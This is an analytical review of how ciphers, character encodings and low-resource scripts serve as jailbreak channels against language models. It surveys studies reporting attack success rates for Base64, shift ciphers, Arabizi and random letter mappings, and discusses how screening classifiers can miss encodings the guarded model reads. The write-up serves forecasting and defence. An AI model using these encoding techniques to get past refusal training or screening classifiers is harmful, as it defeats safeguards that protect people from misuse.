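# Forecasting which encodings become jailbreak channels as AI models grow more capable

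## What makes an encoding a jailbreak channel

Large language models can work with Morse code, simple ciphers, the codes computers use to store characters, and languages that few people write online. Developers train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons, but that training has relied heavily on ordinary writing in widely used languages. A model can therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form and fail to decline it.

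An *encoding*, broadly defined, is any reversible way of rewriting text so that it no longer looks like ordinary prose, such as a cipher, a character code or an unusual script. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to withhold. An encoding or a language becomes a *jailbreak channel* when a model understands harmful requests written in it and answers them usefully while the safeguards miss them.

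Newer models tend to read more encodings than older ones, so the set of possible channels keeps changing. People who assess and defend models therefore need to know whether they can predict which encodings will become channels before an attacker finds out, and whether a cheap, weaker model that checks the traffic can continue to read the encodings that the stronger model it protects can read.

### One sentence in three encodings

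Take the sentence "The library opens at nine."

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | The library opens at nine. |
| Shift cipher, three places | Wkh oleudub rshqv dw qlqh. |
| Base64 | VGhlIGxpYnJhcnkgb3BlbnMgYXQgbmluZS4= |
| Cyrillic letters | Тхе либрары опенс ат нине. |

A shift cipher, or Caesar cipher, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. It preserves word lengths and punctuation, and is easy to undo by hand. Base64 encodes any kind of data as text so that it can pass through systems built for text, such as email. It takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters. "The" becomes "VGhl". Because the splits fall inside letters, no single character in the output stands for a single letter in the input. Spaces are encoded too, so the gaps between words disappear.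 The Cyrillic version is English spelled letter by letter in the Russian alphabet.

A reader who knows how the three encodings work can easily decode them, but a filter that searches for the word "library" would miss it in all three.

### Two layers of defence

Developers protect the model that answers users, the *guarded model*, in two main ways. One is *refusal training*, which teaches the guarded model to decline harmful requests. According to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), developers usually either fine-tune the model on examples of safe behaviour, or collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. The other is a *screening model*, a separate and usually smaller and cheaper model that checks requests, answers or both, and can block them.

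Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about one of the company's Claude models, calls this arrangement "defense in depth," meaning that each mechanism is imperfect but the combination makes misuse hard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the same two layers, plus later analysis of suspicious use, for the company's Astra model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes such layering as a strategy developers in general are adopting.

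The layers act on the text at different points. A screen on the input receives an encoded request as a string of odd characters, which it must either decode or learn to treat as suspicious. The guarded model receives the same characters but works out their meaning, if it can, while composing its answer, so refusal training has to take effect during that process. A screen on the output can then read the answer, which may be in plain language or encoded again.

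The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) screened requests with an input classifier and answers with an output classifier (a classifier is a model that sorts texts into categories, such as harmful and harmless). In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier given only the answer misses some disguised answers, because they make no sense without the request that set up the disguise. To fix this, they used an *exchange classifier*, which classifies the answer together with the request. They also added *activation probes*, small classifiers that take the guarded model's internal numerical states as input instead of its text.

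Blocking every string that looks strange would be simple, but it would also block many legitimate uses. Programmers handle Base64 all the time, and many speakers of Arabic and Hindi type their languages in Latin letters. A harmless exchange that a safeguard blocks or flags is a *false positive*, and developers work hard to keep these rare. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues considered a limit on its use; they reduced the rate to 0.05%. A developer may still choose to block broadly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, and later narrowed the screen, which cut these diversions by about 85%.

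### Four conditions

An encoding works as a jailbreak channel when the guarded model can decode the text and does not refuse, the answer is still useful to the person asking, and the screening model does not flag the exchange.

An encoding works as a jailbreak channel only if the model decodes it while answering. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, gave small open models harmful requests in Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters, and asked them to pick the right meaning from four similar candidates. One model, Qwen3-4B, chose correctly 78.5% of the time. When asked to respond to the requests directly, it mostly went off topic and refused only 5% of them, compared with 94% of the same requests in Arabic script. A decoding test alone would have overstated how much the model used its ability to read Arabizi when answering.

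The chance that a harmful request gets a useful answer past both layers is the product of four probabilities: that the model decodes the request, that it then does not refuse, that its answer is useful given both of those, and that the screen misses the whole exchange. If any of these is close to zero, the channel is closed. A probability near zero can also make the others hard to measure, because if a model cannot read a cipher, nobody can learn whether it would refuse harmful requests written in that cipher.

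### The 2023 starting point

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) encountered this in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*. They built CipherChat, a framework for testing models in conversations held entirely in an encoding. A program encodes the request, the model is meant to reply in the same encoding, and a program decodes the reply. The prompt also explained the encoding and gave examples written in it. They tested two OpenAI models from June 2023, GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4, on 199 items from each of eleven domains of unsafe content, in English and Chinese.

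Human annotators read 50 answers per encoding and judged whether each was valid, meaning natural and relevant. Separately, GPT-4 judged which answers in the full test were unsafe. With a three-place shift cipher, GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer 0% of the time and GPT-4 94% of the time. GPT-3.5 was safe from this cipher because it could not understand it. GPT-4 could, and 73.4% of its answers to requests about crime were unsafe. Averaged over all eleven domains, the most effective English encoding got past GPT-4's safety training in 72.1% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 23.7%. When the researchers supplied harmful examples in plain text and used no cipher, 1.0% of GPT-4's answers to crime requests were unsafe, as were 3.5% of GPT-3.5's.

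The paper's title sums up the lesson most readers took from it, and the averages support that lesson, but some of its other results fit less well. On crime requests in Chinese, written as Unicode character numbers, GPT-4 gave valid answers more often than GPT-3.5 (98% against 72%) and unsafe answers less often (10.7% against 26.6%), although across all domains GPT-4 was again the less safe of the two. In one condition, the prompt kept the cipher framing but left every word in ordinary language, and GPT-4's answers to English crime requests were still unsafe 70.9% of the time. The wording around the ciphers was therefore probably responsible for a good part of the unsafe answers.

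Since then, developers have added screens and strengthened refusal training. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the institute's testers now need several hours to find a general jailbreak, up from minutes one model generation earlier, and that every system can still be bypassed in some way.

### Why better decoding does not settle the outcome

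More capable models decode more, and that much is fairly dependable. The other three conditions respond to capability in their own ways.

Whether a model refuses depends mostly on what its developer trains it to do. A model that reads a cipher fluently is better able to notice that a message is harmful, but it may still comply. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that scores on capability benchmarks account for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and credited the improvements to engineering effort. Results from recent releases are mixed, though they are not specific to encodings. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic reported in a 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave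 undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Jailbreaks tend to reduce the quality of a model's answers less as models grow more capable, which makes those answers more useful to an attacker. A model that spends its effort on decoding a cipher may answer badly. The loss in quality that a jailbreak causes is called the *jailbreak tax*. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to Claude models of increasing strength. The average loss on their benchmarks was 33.1% for the weakest model and 7.7% for the strongest at its highest reasoning setting.

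Improving the guarded model does not directly improve the screen. The relevant factor is the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between the two models. It widens if the developer upgrades only the guarded model, and it can shrink again when the developer rebuilds the screen from a newer model, as Anthropic has done. A gap does not always create a jailbreak channel. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried rarely got past the deployed classifier, including some that barely reduced the guarded model's performance.

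A hypothetical example shows how these changes interact. Suppose a model decodes half of the requests in some encoding, refuses half of those it decodes, and answers 60% of the rest usefully, and the screen misses 20% of those answers. Then 3% of requests get through. Its successor decodes 90% of requests and answers 90% usefully when it doesn't refuse. If refusal and screening stay the same, about 8% of requests get through. If better training also raises the refusal rate from 50% to 90%, only 1.6% get through, despite the same improvement in decoding.

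### Counting refusals, garbled answers and harmful answers

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer under a given method and number of tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it out for *n* requests with up to *K* tries each:

ASR = (number of requests with at least one success in *K* tries) / *n*

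The number of tries and the judge that decides what counts as a success can both change the result greatly. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, ninety tries give about a 60% chance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared and the judge measures what it is meant to measure. Many published comparisons do not meet both conditions.

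For encodings, the bigger source of error is how answers are judged. A common shortcut is to search the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count everything without one as a success. But a model that cannot make sense of a request seldom apologises, and instead produces nonsense, changes the subject or translates. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models with requests in languages that have little training text. The keyword method gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a stricter judge, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, gave 2.7%. When they read the 50 final answers selected for one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) had already warned in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so counting non-refusals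 overstates the attack's success.

In Bin Safi's full results, averaged over ten open models, refusals fell from 93.2% in Arabic script to 25.4% in Arabizi, but 64.2% of the Arabizi answers were off topic, 5.5% were unusable and only 5.0% were on topic. Counting only refusals would make Arabizi look like a jailbreak that works three times out of four. Of all 12,000 answers in the study, across six ways of writing the requests, 116 (1.0%) contained specific harmful content. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the 1% figure should not be applied to the strongest systems.

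Garbled answers matter most for a forecast because they come from requests that the model failed to read or act on, and a more capable successor may well be able to do both. Some of these requests will then get refusals and others harmful answers, but the proportions can't be predicted from today's garbled output.

A high refusal rate can also mislead. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) encoded harmful requests, and harmless ones on matching themes, by swapping letters for look-alike characters. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were encoded, it refused 99% of each. A test with only harmful requests would have given the model an almost perfect score, even though it had stopped distinguishing them from harmless ones.

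## How models learn to read ciphers and character encodings

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web. That collection includes puzzle forum posts with hints hidden in simple ciphers, encyclopedia articles that explain how ciphers work, and program files that contain Base64 data. A model predicts such text better if it can decode the encoded parts, so it develops some ability to read encodings without anyone setting out to teach it.

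A model can decode a text by recalling an encoding it already knows, learning an unfamiliar one from examples in the prompt, or working through the text letter by letter. These methods have different limits, so a forecast depends on which one the model is using.

### Three routes to decoding

Cryptographers call the original message the plaintext and the encoded message the ciphertext. With a three-place shift, the plaintext "tea" becomes the ciphertext "whd".

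A model can decode "whd" by recall if its training data contained enough text in this cipher for it to learn the letter pairs, and perhaps some whole words. Recall gives the answer at once but works only for encodings that were common in the training data.

*In-context learning* means picking up a new task from examples in the prompt, without further training. Here the prompt would contain several plaintexts with their ciphertexts, and the model would infer the mapping. In principle, this works even for a newly invented encoding.

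A model that reasons step by step can decode a cipher by writing out how the rule applies to each letter. If the cipher shifts letters forward by three, the model writes that W is the 23rd letter and that three places back is the 20th, T. It needs the rule and enough room to write out the steps, but it doesn't need to have seen much text in that cipher before.

Models often combine the routes. They may decode the first few words of a sentence properly and then guess the rest from the context.

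### Recall: the 25 shifts of the alphabet

The same procedure undoes all 25 possible shifts of the English alphabet, so a person who can undo a shift of three can also undo a shift of two. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same was true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They encoded 100 ordinary news sentences with each shift, told the models which shift had been used, and showed them one worked example.

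GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and about half with a shift of thirteen. It decoded fewer than 3% on each of the other 22 shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of thirteen and none with any other shift.

One, three and thirteen were also the most common shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text. People who explain ciphers often start with a shift of one, Julius Caesar used three, and online forums use thirteen to hide spoilers. A shift of thirteen was about 60 times as common as a shift of two. Accuracy did not match frequency perfectly, since GPT-4 did better on one and three than on thirteen, which was by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents than C4 does.

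GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in a shift of twelve, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The paper explains this with Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable plaintext for a given ciphertext amounts to maximising

P(ciphertext | plaintext) × P(plaintext)

The first factor measures how well a candidate fits the ciphertext, and the second measures how likely the candidate is as a piece of writing. For a shift cipher, the first factor should be one for the correct plaintext and zero for any other, so the second should make no difference. But a model that only roughly understands the cipher gives some weight to several candidates, and it tends to choose the most ordinary sentence among them. GPT-4's results with a shift of thirteen fit this account, since its accuracy was 51% when the plaintext was an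 ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words.

These results are from 2023, and the prompts asked for an answer without intermediate steps. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones, not that models can't do them.

Another of their tests suggests that a cipher's rarity hinders models less in reading it than in writing it. The test used five versions of Pig Latin that differ only in the syllable added to words beginning with a vowel. Both models were better at writing the more common versions, but the version made no significant difference when they translated back into English. Dropping an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. A jailbreak that encodes only the request and lets the model answer in plain language requires the model only to read the cipher.

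### Learning a new mapping from examples

To measure in-context learning separately from recall, researchers need an encoding that cannot have been in the training data. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, made one by replacing words with fixed, randomly chosen substitutes, so "school" might always become "apple". In a control version, each occurrence of "school" became a different random word, so there was no mapping to learn. The models did ordinary tasks on both versions, such as judging whether a product review was positive. Any advantage over the control had to come from the consistent mapping.

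The advantage was real but small. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly, against 64.7% in the control. With 50 examples, the difference grew to 10.1 points. Across four models and four tasks, the advantage ranged from slightly below zero to 9.5 points. It was no larger for Llama 3.1 70B than for the 8B version, although the larger model did better on both kinds of text. That last result may not hold for the strongest current systems, because the study tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

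In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on shift ciphers with uncommon shifts of six, nine and twelve. They gave it 50 examples, enough to show the mapping for every letter, and told it to output only the answer. The examples hardly helped. In decoding, the *character error rate*, which is the number of single-character corrections the output needs divided by the length of the correct answer, was 55% without examples and 58% with them.

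A single example can help much more when the cipher is familiar. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, found that GPT-4o decoded 66% of texts in a three-place shift without examples and 90% when the prompt included one example of each cipher in the test. The contrast between these two results fits the distinction Fang and colleagues draw between retrieving a task from training and learning a new one. The example probably helped GPT-4o identify which familiar cipher to apply.

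A model can get something from enciphered text even when its decoding score is low. *Rashid* (2026) describes a framework that disguises real languages with ciphers to study how models learn a language from the prompt. When the researchers asked a model to decipher the text, its output was close to random, scoring below 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap. It usually mistook disguised Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English. The researchers therefore attribute any success it had on the disguised text to learning it as a new language rather than recovering the original. Attackers have also taught models invented letter mappings, with results that depend on whether the model refuses as well as whether it can read the text.

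### Working through the letters

GPT-4o did much better on Caesar ciphers with uncommon shifts when it wrote out its steps. Musawi and Lu tested it in December 2024 on 25 short English texts per shift. With a prompt that set no output format, it listed the letter mappings before answering, and decoded all the texts with a shift of three, 80% with a shift of six and 68% with nine. When encoding, it did not list the mappings, and it scored 64%, 0% and 0% for the same shifts.

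Even with written steps, GPT-4o was still biased toward familiar words. It decoded only 28% to 40% of the texts when the plaintext consisted of nonsense words, even though the procedure is the same as for real words.

Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary chat models on nine ciphers. Four substitute other symbols for letters, two are transposition ciphers, which rearrange the characters, and the researchers built or adapted the other three. They encoded 262 texts, mostly imitations of personal, business and police records, in each cipher, for a total of 2,358 problems. For each problem, the model was given three pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, had to infer the rule, and got credit only if it decoded a new text exactly.

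The table gives the percentage of texts that four of the models decoded. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are chat models, and DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 are reasoning models.

| Cipher | What it does | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot13 | Shifts letters thirteen places | 32 | 83 | 73 | 60 |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z | 15 | 75 | 59 | 79 |
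| Polybius | Replaces a letter with its row and column in a grid | 2 | 73 | 44 | 79 |
| Vigenère | Changes the shift from letter to letter, following a keyword | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Reverse | Writes the text backwards | 28 | 64 | 11 | 15 |
| SwapPairs | Swaps neighbouring characters | 0 | 7 | 0 | 32 |
| DualAvgCode | Replaces a letter with its two neighbours in the alphabet | 0 | 5 | 24 | 50 |
| ParityShift | Moves a letter one place forward or back, depending on its character code | 1 | 58 | 13 | 12 |
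| WordShift | Rotates the letters within each word | 8 | 39 | 8 | 30 |
| Average | | 10 | 45 | 26 | 41 |

Most other models did far worse. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 9%, and the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral models all averaged below 1%.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so the two make a useful comparison. Reasoning raised the average score from 10% to 26%, with the largest gains on ciphers that a reader can undo one letter at a time, but lowered the score on reversed text from 28% to 11%. The reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored higher on average and lower on reversed text than the standard version. Li and colleagues examined the errors and suggest that reasoning models overanalyse simple problems.

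Much of R1's difficulty was in identifying the cipher. When a follow-up test named the algorithm, R1's score rose by 32 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by only 5. An attacker can also name the encoding, so tests that make the model identify it may underestimate the risk.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average without being a reasoning model, so a model can score well without long chains of steps. It also relied on context. When the researchers added noise to 40 of the most predictable texts, its accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and the accuracy of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24% to 6%.

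Reasoning can also fail at the last step. DeepSeek-R1 failed all five times Musawi and Lu asked it to encode two nonsense words. It got one letter wrong in one attempt and swapped two neighbouring letters in each of the other four. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, often decoded nonsense words, treated the result as a possible mistake because it wasn't English, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

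When asked in the same study to write a program for the cipher as well as the answer, GPT-4o often got the answer wrong, but every program ran and gave the correct result. A model that can run its own code therefore does not have to decode the text itself. These tests allowed no outside tools, so they understate what a system with a code interpreter can read.

### Tokens and the Bacon cipher

Models receive text as *tokens*, which are frequent strings of characters from a fixed list, rather than one letter at a time. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. A common English word is often a single token. The same word in a cipher is a rare string, so the tokenizer breaks it into several fragments whose boundaries are unrelated to the cipher's structure.

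Tokenizers split ciphertext into odd fragments, which makes it longer in tokens and hides the letters that the model has to convert. The hidden letters are probably the smaller problem. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both spelled more than 99% correctly. This shows that the models can recover the letters in common tokens, but the test didn't measure how well they handle the fragments in ciphertext.

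Maskey and colleagues used GPT-4's tokenizer to measure the increase in length. They also tested seven models on 501 texts in each of nine forms. The table shows the token counts and the share of texts that two of the models decoded exactly when given no examples.

| Form | Tokens, relative to plain text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-place shift | 2.48 | 98% | 66% |
| Atbash | 2.44 | 92% | 12% |
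| Morse code | 6.90 | 96% | 81% |
| Bacon cipher | 7.93 | 0% | 0% |
| Rail fence | 2.28 | 0% | 0% |
| Vigenère | 2.41 | 1% | 1% |

The Bacon cipher, which Francis Bacon devised around 1600, replaces each letter with a group of five symbols, each an A or a B. In the 26-letter version, "tea" becomes BAABB AABAA AAAAA, and anyone with the list of groups can read it. The researchers wrote the groups without spaces, so tokens could begin in one letter's group and end in the next.

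None of the seven models decoded more than 1% of the Bacon texts, even with an example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did little better than chance on a finer measure, *Levenshtein similarity*. This measure scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how many single-character edits separate them, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.20 on the Bacon cipher and 0.21 on AES, a modern encryption method that nobody can read without the key. Random guesses scored about 0.19.

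The paper attributes the failure to the Bacon cipher's rarity in training data and to its length, since it multiplies the number of tokens by eight. But length alone cannot explain the failure, because the stronger models read Morse code well even though it multiplies the number of tokens by nearly seven. The models also could not read the rail fence cipher, which only doubles the token count. It writes the text in a zigzag across three lines and then reads off each line. Familiarity fits these results better than length does, although a handful of ciphers is too few to separate the two properly.

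Part of the failure may also come from the test itself, which limited each answer to 1,536 tokens. An average Bacon text takes up 760, so a model had little room to copy out the groups and convert them one by one. This particularly handicapped o4-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, which decoded 88% of the Atbash texts but none of the Bacon texts. A current model with a higher token limit might do much better.

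A low score on one test is weak evidence that a model cannot read an encoding, because the prompt can matter as much as the cipher. In this benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded at most 4% of the texts shifted by three places, but in tests by Li and colleagues it decoded 55% of the texts shifted by thirteen places. The prompts also differed, with three examples of the relevant cipher in one case and at most one in the other.

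How often a model decodes a text also depends on whether the text is harmful. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of harmless texts encoded with a three-place letter shift, but only 64% of harmful instructions. Testers who want to know what a model can read should therefore use harmless text, because a refusal can look like a failure to decode.

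### Decoding by newer models

The models in these benchmarks date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models can read more encodings. In their study of 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues also examined transcripts of three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, from least to most capable) answering graduate-level science questions, many of them in cipher. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

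Decoding success correlated with precision on the task itself (*r* = 0.793, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). Squaring *r* gives 0.63, so differences in decoding statistically account for about 63% of the variation in precision. This doesn't mean decoding causes all of that variation, because stronger models are better at both reading ciphers and answering science questions.

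Another result supports the idea that decoding limited the weakest model, Haiku 4.5. Under the jailbreaks, it lost between 26% and 35% of its accuracy, regardless of how much reasoning a benchmark required. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that it usually failed at decoding, before it could start on the question. The three stronger models they tested most recently lost more accuracy on benchmarks that required more reasoning.

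The audit is more relevant to jailbreaks than the benchmarks are, because it looked at models that had to decode a question and answer it in the same exchange. But it covers only one developer's models. It also gives an overall correlation rather than a score for each cipher, so it doesn't show how close Haiku 4.5 came to reading the four ciphers it failed on.

### Does the ability appear suddenly?

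In the 2023 shift-cipher study, GPT-3.5 decoded none of the sentences encoded with a three-place shift, while GPT-4 decoded 76%. If the ability to read a cipher appears this abruptly, developers will not be able to predict it by testing weaker models.

Wei and colleagues made the general case for such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing, as Musawi and Lu summarise it, that these abilities appear because of the choice of metric rather than a fundamental change in how models behave.

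A jump in a model's score can come from the metric. For example, if a model decodes each character correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it decodes a whole 50-character sentence correctly with probability *p*^50.

| Accuracy per character | Accuracy on the whole sentence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A model that decodes 90% of characters correctly almost never gets a full sentence right. At 99%, it gets most sentences right. Steady improvement on individual characters would therefore look like a new ability to someone who scored only whole sentences.

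This argument has two main replies. The first is that for many tasks only a complete answer is useful, so a jump in complete answers is a real jump in what the model can do. The second is that some abilities may stay at chance level for a long time even under a metric that gives partial credit. Ciphers are a good test of both replies because researchers can score the same output by whole text and by character.

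On familiar ciphers, the results mostly support Schaeffer and colleagues. Musawi and Lu tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on English texts with each letter shifted three places. Both scored 0% on whole texts, but the character error rate fell from 87% in the 8B model to 72% in the 70B model. From the 7B to the 32B version of Qwen 2.5, the character error rate fell from 80% to 56%, while the whole-text score rose only from 0% to 14%. Character accuracy was therefore already improving before whole-text scores rose much. Li and colleagues likewise found that o1 and R1 often scored above 0.80 on Levenshtein similarity, though they decoded fewer than half of the texts exactly.

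The second reply has some support on less familiar ciphers. With a shift of nine, the character error rate was 91% for both sizes of Llama, so giving partial credit showed no improvement in the larger model. In Qwen, the rate fell from 92% in the smaller model to 80% in the larger one.

The CipherBank results allow a rough test of the assumption that errors are independent. The benchmark's shorter texts average 70 characters and its longer ones 182. The reasoning model o1 decoded 48% of the shorter texts. If every character carried the same independent risk of error, o1 should have decoded only about 15% of the longer ones, but it decoded 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell only from 49% to 48%. These averages mix ciphers that a model reads well with ciphers that it can hardly read, which would explain much of the difference between the predicted and actual results. Errors tend to cluster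 by cipher, so a formula that assumes independent errors exaggerates the effect of length when applied to an average over many ciphers.

The argument that only complete answers count is weaker for jailbreaks than for most tasks. A model can understand a request with several wrong letters, so a channel can open before exact decoding becomes reliable. Character-based scores can instead overstate how well a model understood the text, because a small error can change the meaning. In one example from Maskey and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini turned "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations", yet the whole sentence still scored 0.95 for similarity.

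For ciphers that models can already partly read, much of the apparently sudden improvement comes from scoring whole texts, and character-level scores can show progress earlier. They did not help in the Bacon cipher test, where every model scored close to random on both similarity and exact decoding, so neither measure showed which model was closest to reading the cipher.

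## Why refusal can fail on encoded requests that a model understands

The CipherChat tests showed that a model can understand an encoded harmful request and still comply with it. Researchers have proposed two explanations, which lead to different forecasts for more capable models. One is that refusal training didn't cover that kind of text. The other is that decoding uses up capacity the model needs to judge whether a request is harmful.

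### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, coined the term *mismatched generalization* for the gap between what a model can do and what its refusal training covers. A model gets its general abilities from pretraining on a huge and varied collection of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. Some inputs are similar enough to the pretraining text for the model to follow them, but too unlike the refusal examples for it to decline. Their main example was Base64. They suggested that large models probably learned it in pretraining and that refusal training probably contained nothing so unnatural, but they could not check either guess because the developers had not released the training data.

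The study tested 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. The answers were sorted by hand, and an answer counted as unclear if the model misunderstood the request or went off topic. In the table's Base64 tests, the model was also told to reply in Base64.

| Model and form of request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
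| GPT-4, plain text | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3, Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4, shift of thirteen | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude v1.3, shift of thirteen | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely gave harmful answers to Base64 requests because it could not understand them. GPT-4 could understand them, and it answered a third and refused the rest. Its refusal training therefore carried over to Base64 to a fair extent, even if developers had included no Base64 examples in it.

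Unfamiliar input cannot fully explain these failures. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 9% of the time when only the request was in Base64, 6% when only the reply was, and 34% when both were. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that what a model has already written in a reply affects whether it goes on to refuse.

They argued that larger models and more data would not solve the problem, because a larger model has more abilities that safety training must cover. They expected that GPT-5 might follow requests written in ROT13 (each letter shifted by thirteen places), which GPT-4 mostly could not follow. Size did help against some other jailbreaks. Two role-play jailbreaks worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on 75% and 50% of requests to GPT-4.

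The same kind of failure occurs without any encoding. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues found it in translated requests and in requests spread over several messages or images (*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*). *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the failure to overfitting, in which a model trained on limited safety data learns the patterns in those examples too narrowly.

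### Computational overload

In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) offered a different explanation, *computational overload*. A model that converses in an encoding has to translate in both directions, work out an answer and judge whether the request is harmful, all with a limited amount of computation. If translation takes up more of that computation, the model does worse at the other tasks, including the safety judgment. Refusal could then fail even on an encoding that refusal training had covered.

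Both accounts imply that new channels open as models improve, but they differ on what happens afterwards.

| Situation | Mismatched generalization | Computational overload |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes just able to read an encoding | Harmful answers appear, unless refusal training extends that far | Harmful answers appear, because decoding leaves little capacity for anything else |
| Its successor reads the same encoding easily | Harmful answers continue until training covers the encoding | Refusals return without special training |
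| An encoding is unfamiliar but easy to decode | Refusal fails | Refusal holds |
| A plain-text request comes with a long, demanding and harmless task | Refusal holds, if training covered such prompts | Refusal weakens |

Both could also be true at once. Most experiments cannot separate them, because unfamiliar encodings tend to be hard ones.

### Random mappings of adjustable difficulty

A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, such as a cipher in which every letter has its own fixed substitute. Huang and colleagues generated such mappings at random and taught them to models in context, so the mappings could not have been in any model's training data. They controlled the difficulty by changing how many letters the mapping replaced and how long the substitutes were.

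The study tested five models on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Each request got up to 20 tries on the Claude models and 36 or 40 on the GPT models, with a new mapping every time, and one harmful answer counted as a success. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers first, and people then removed those it had wrongly marked as harmful. The last column of the table shows the combined result for 11 encoding attacks from earlier research.

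| Model | Random mappings | Tries allowed | 11 known encodings, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 36 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 28.1% |

All of these models date from 2024, and none had a separate screening model in this part of the study. On every model, allowing repeated attempts more than doubled the success rate compared with a single attempt.

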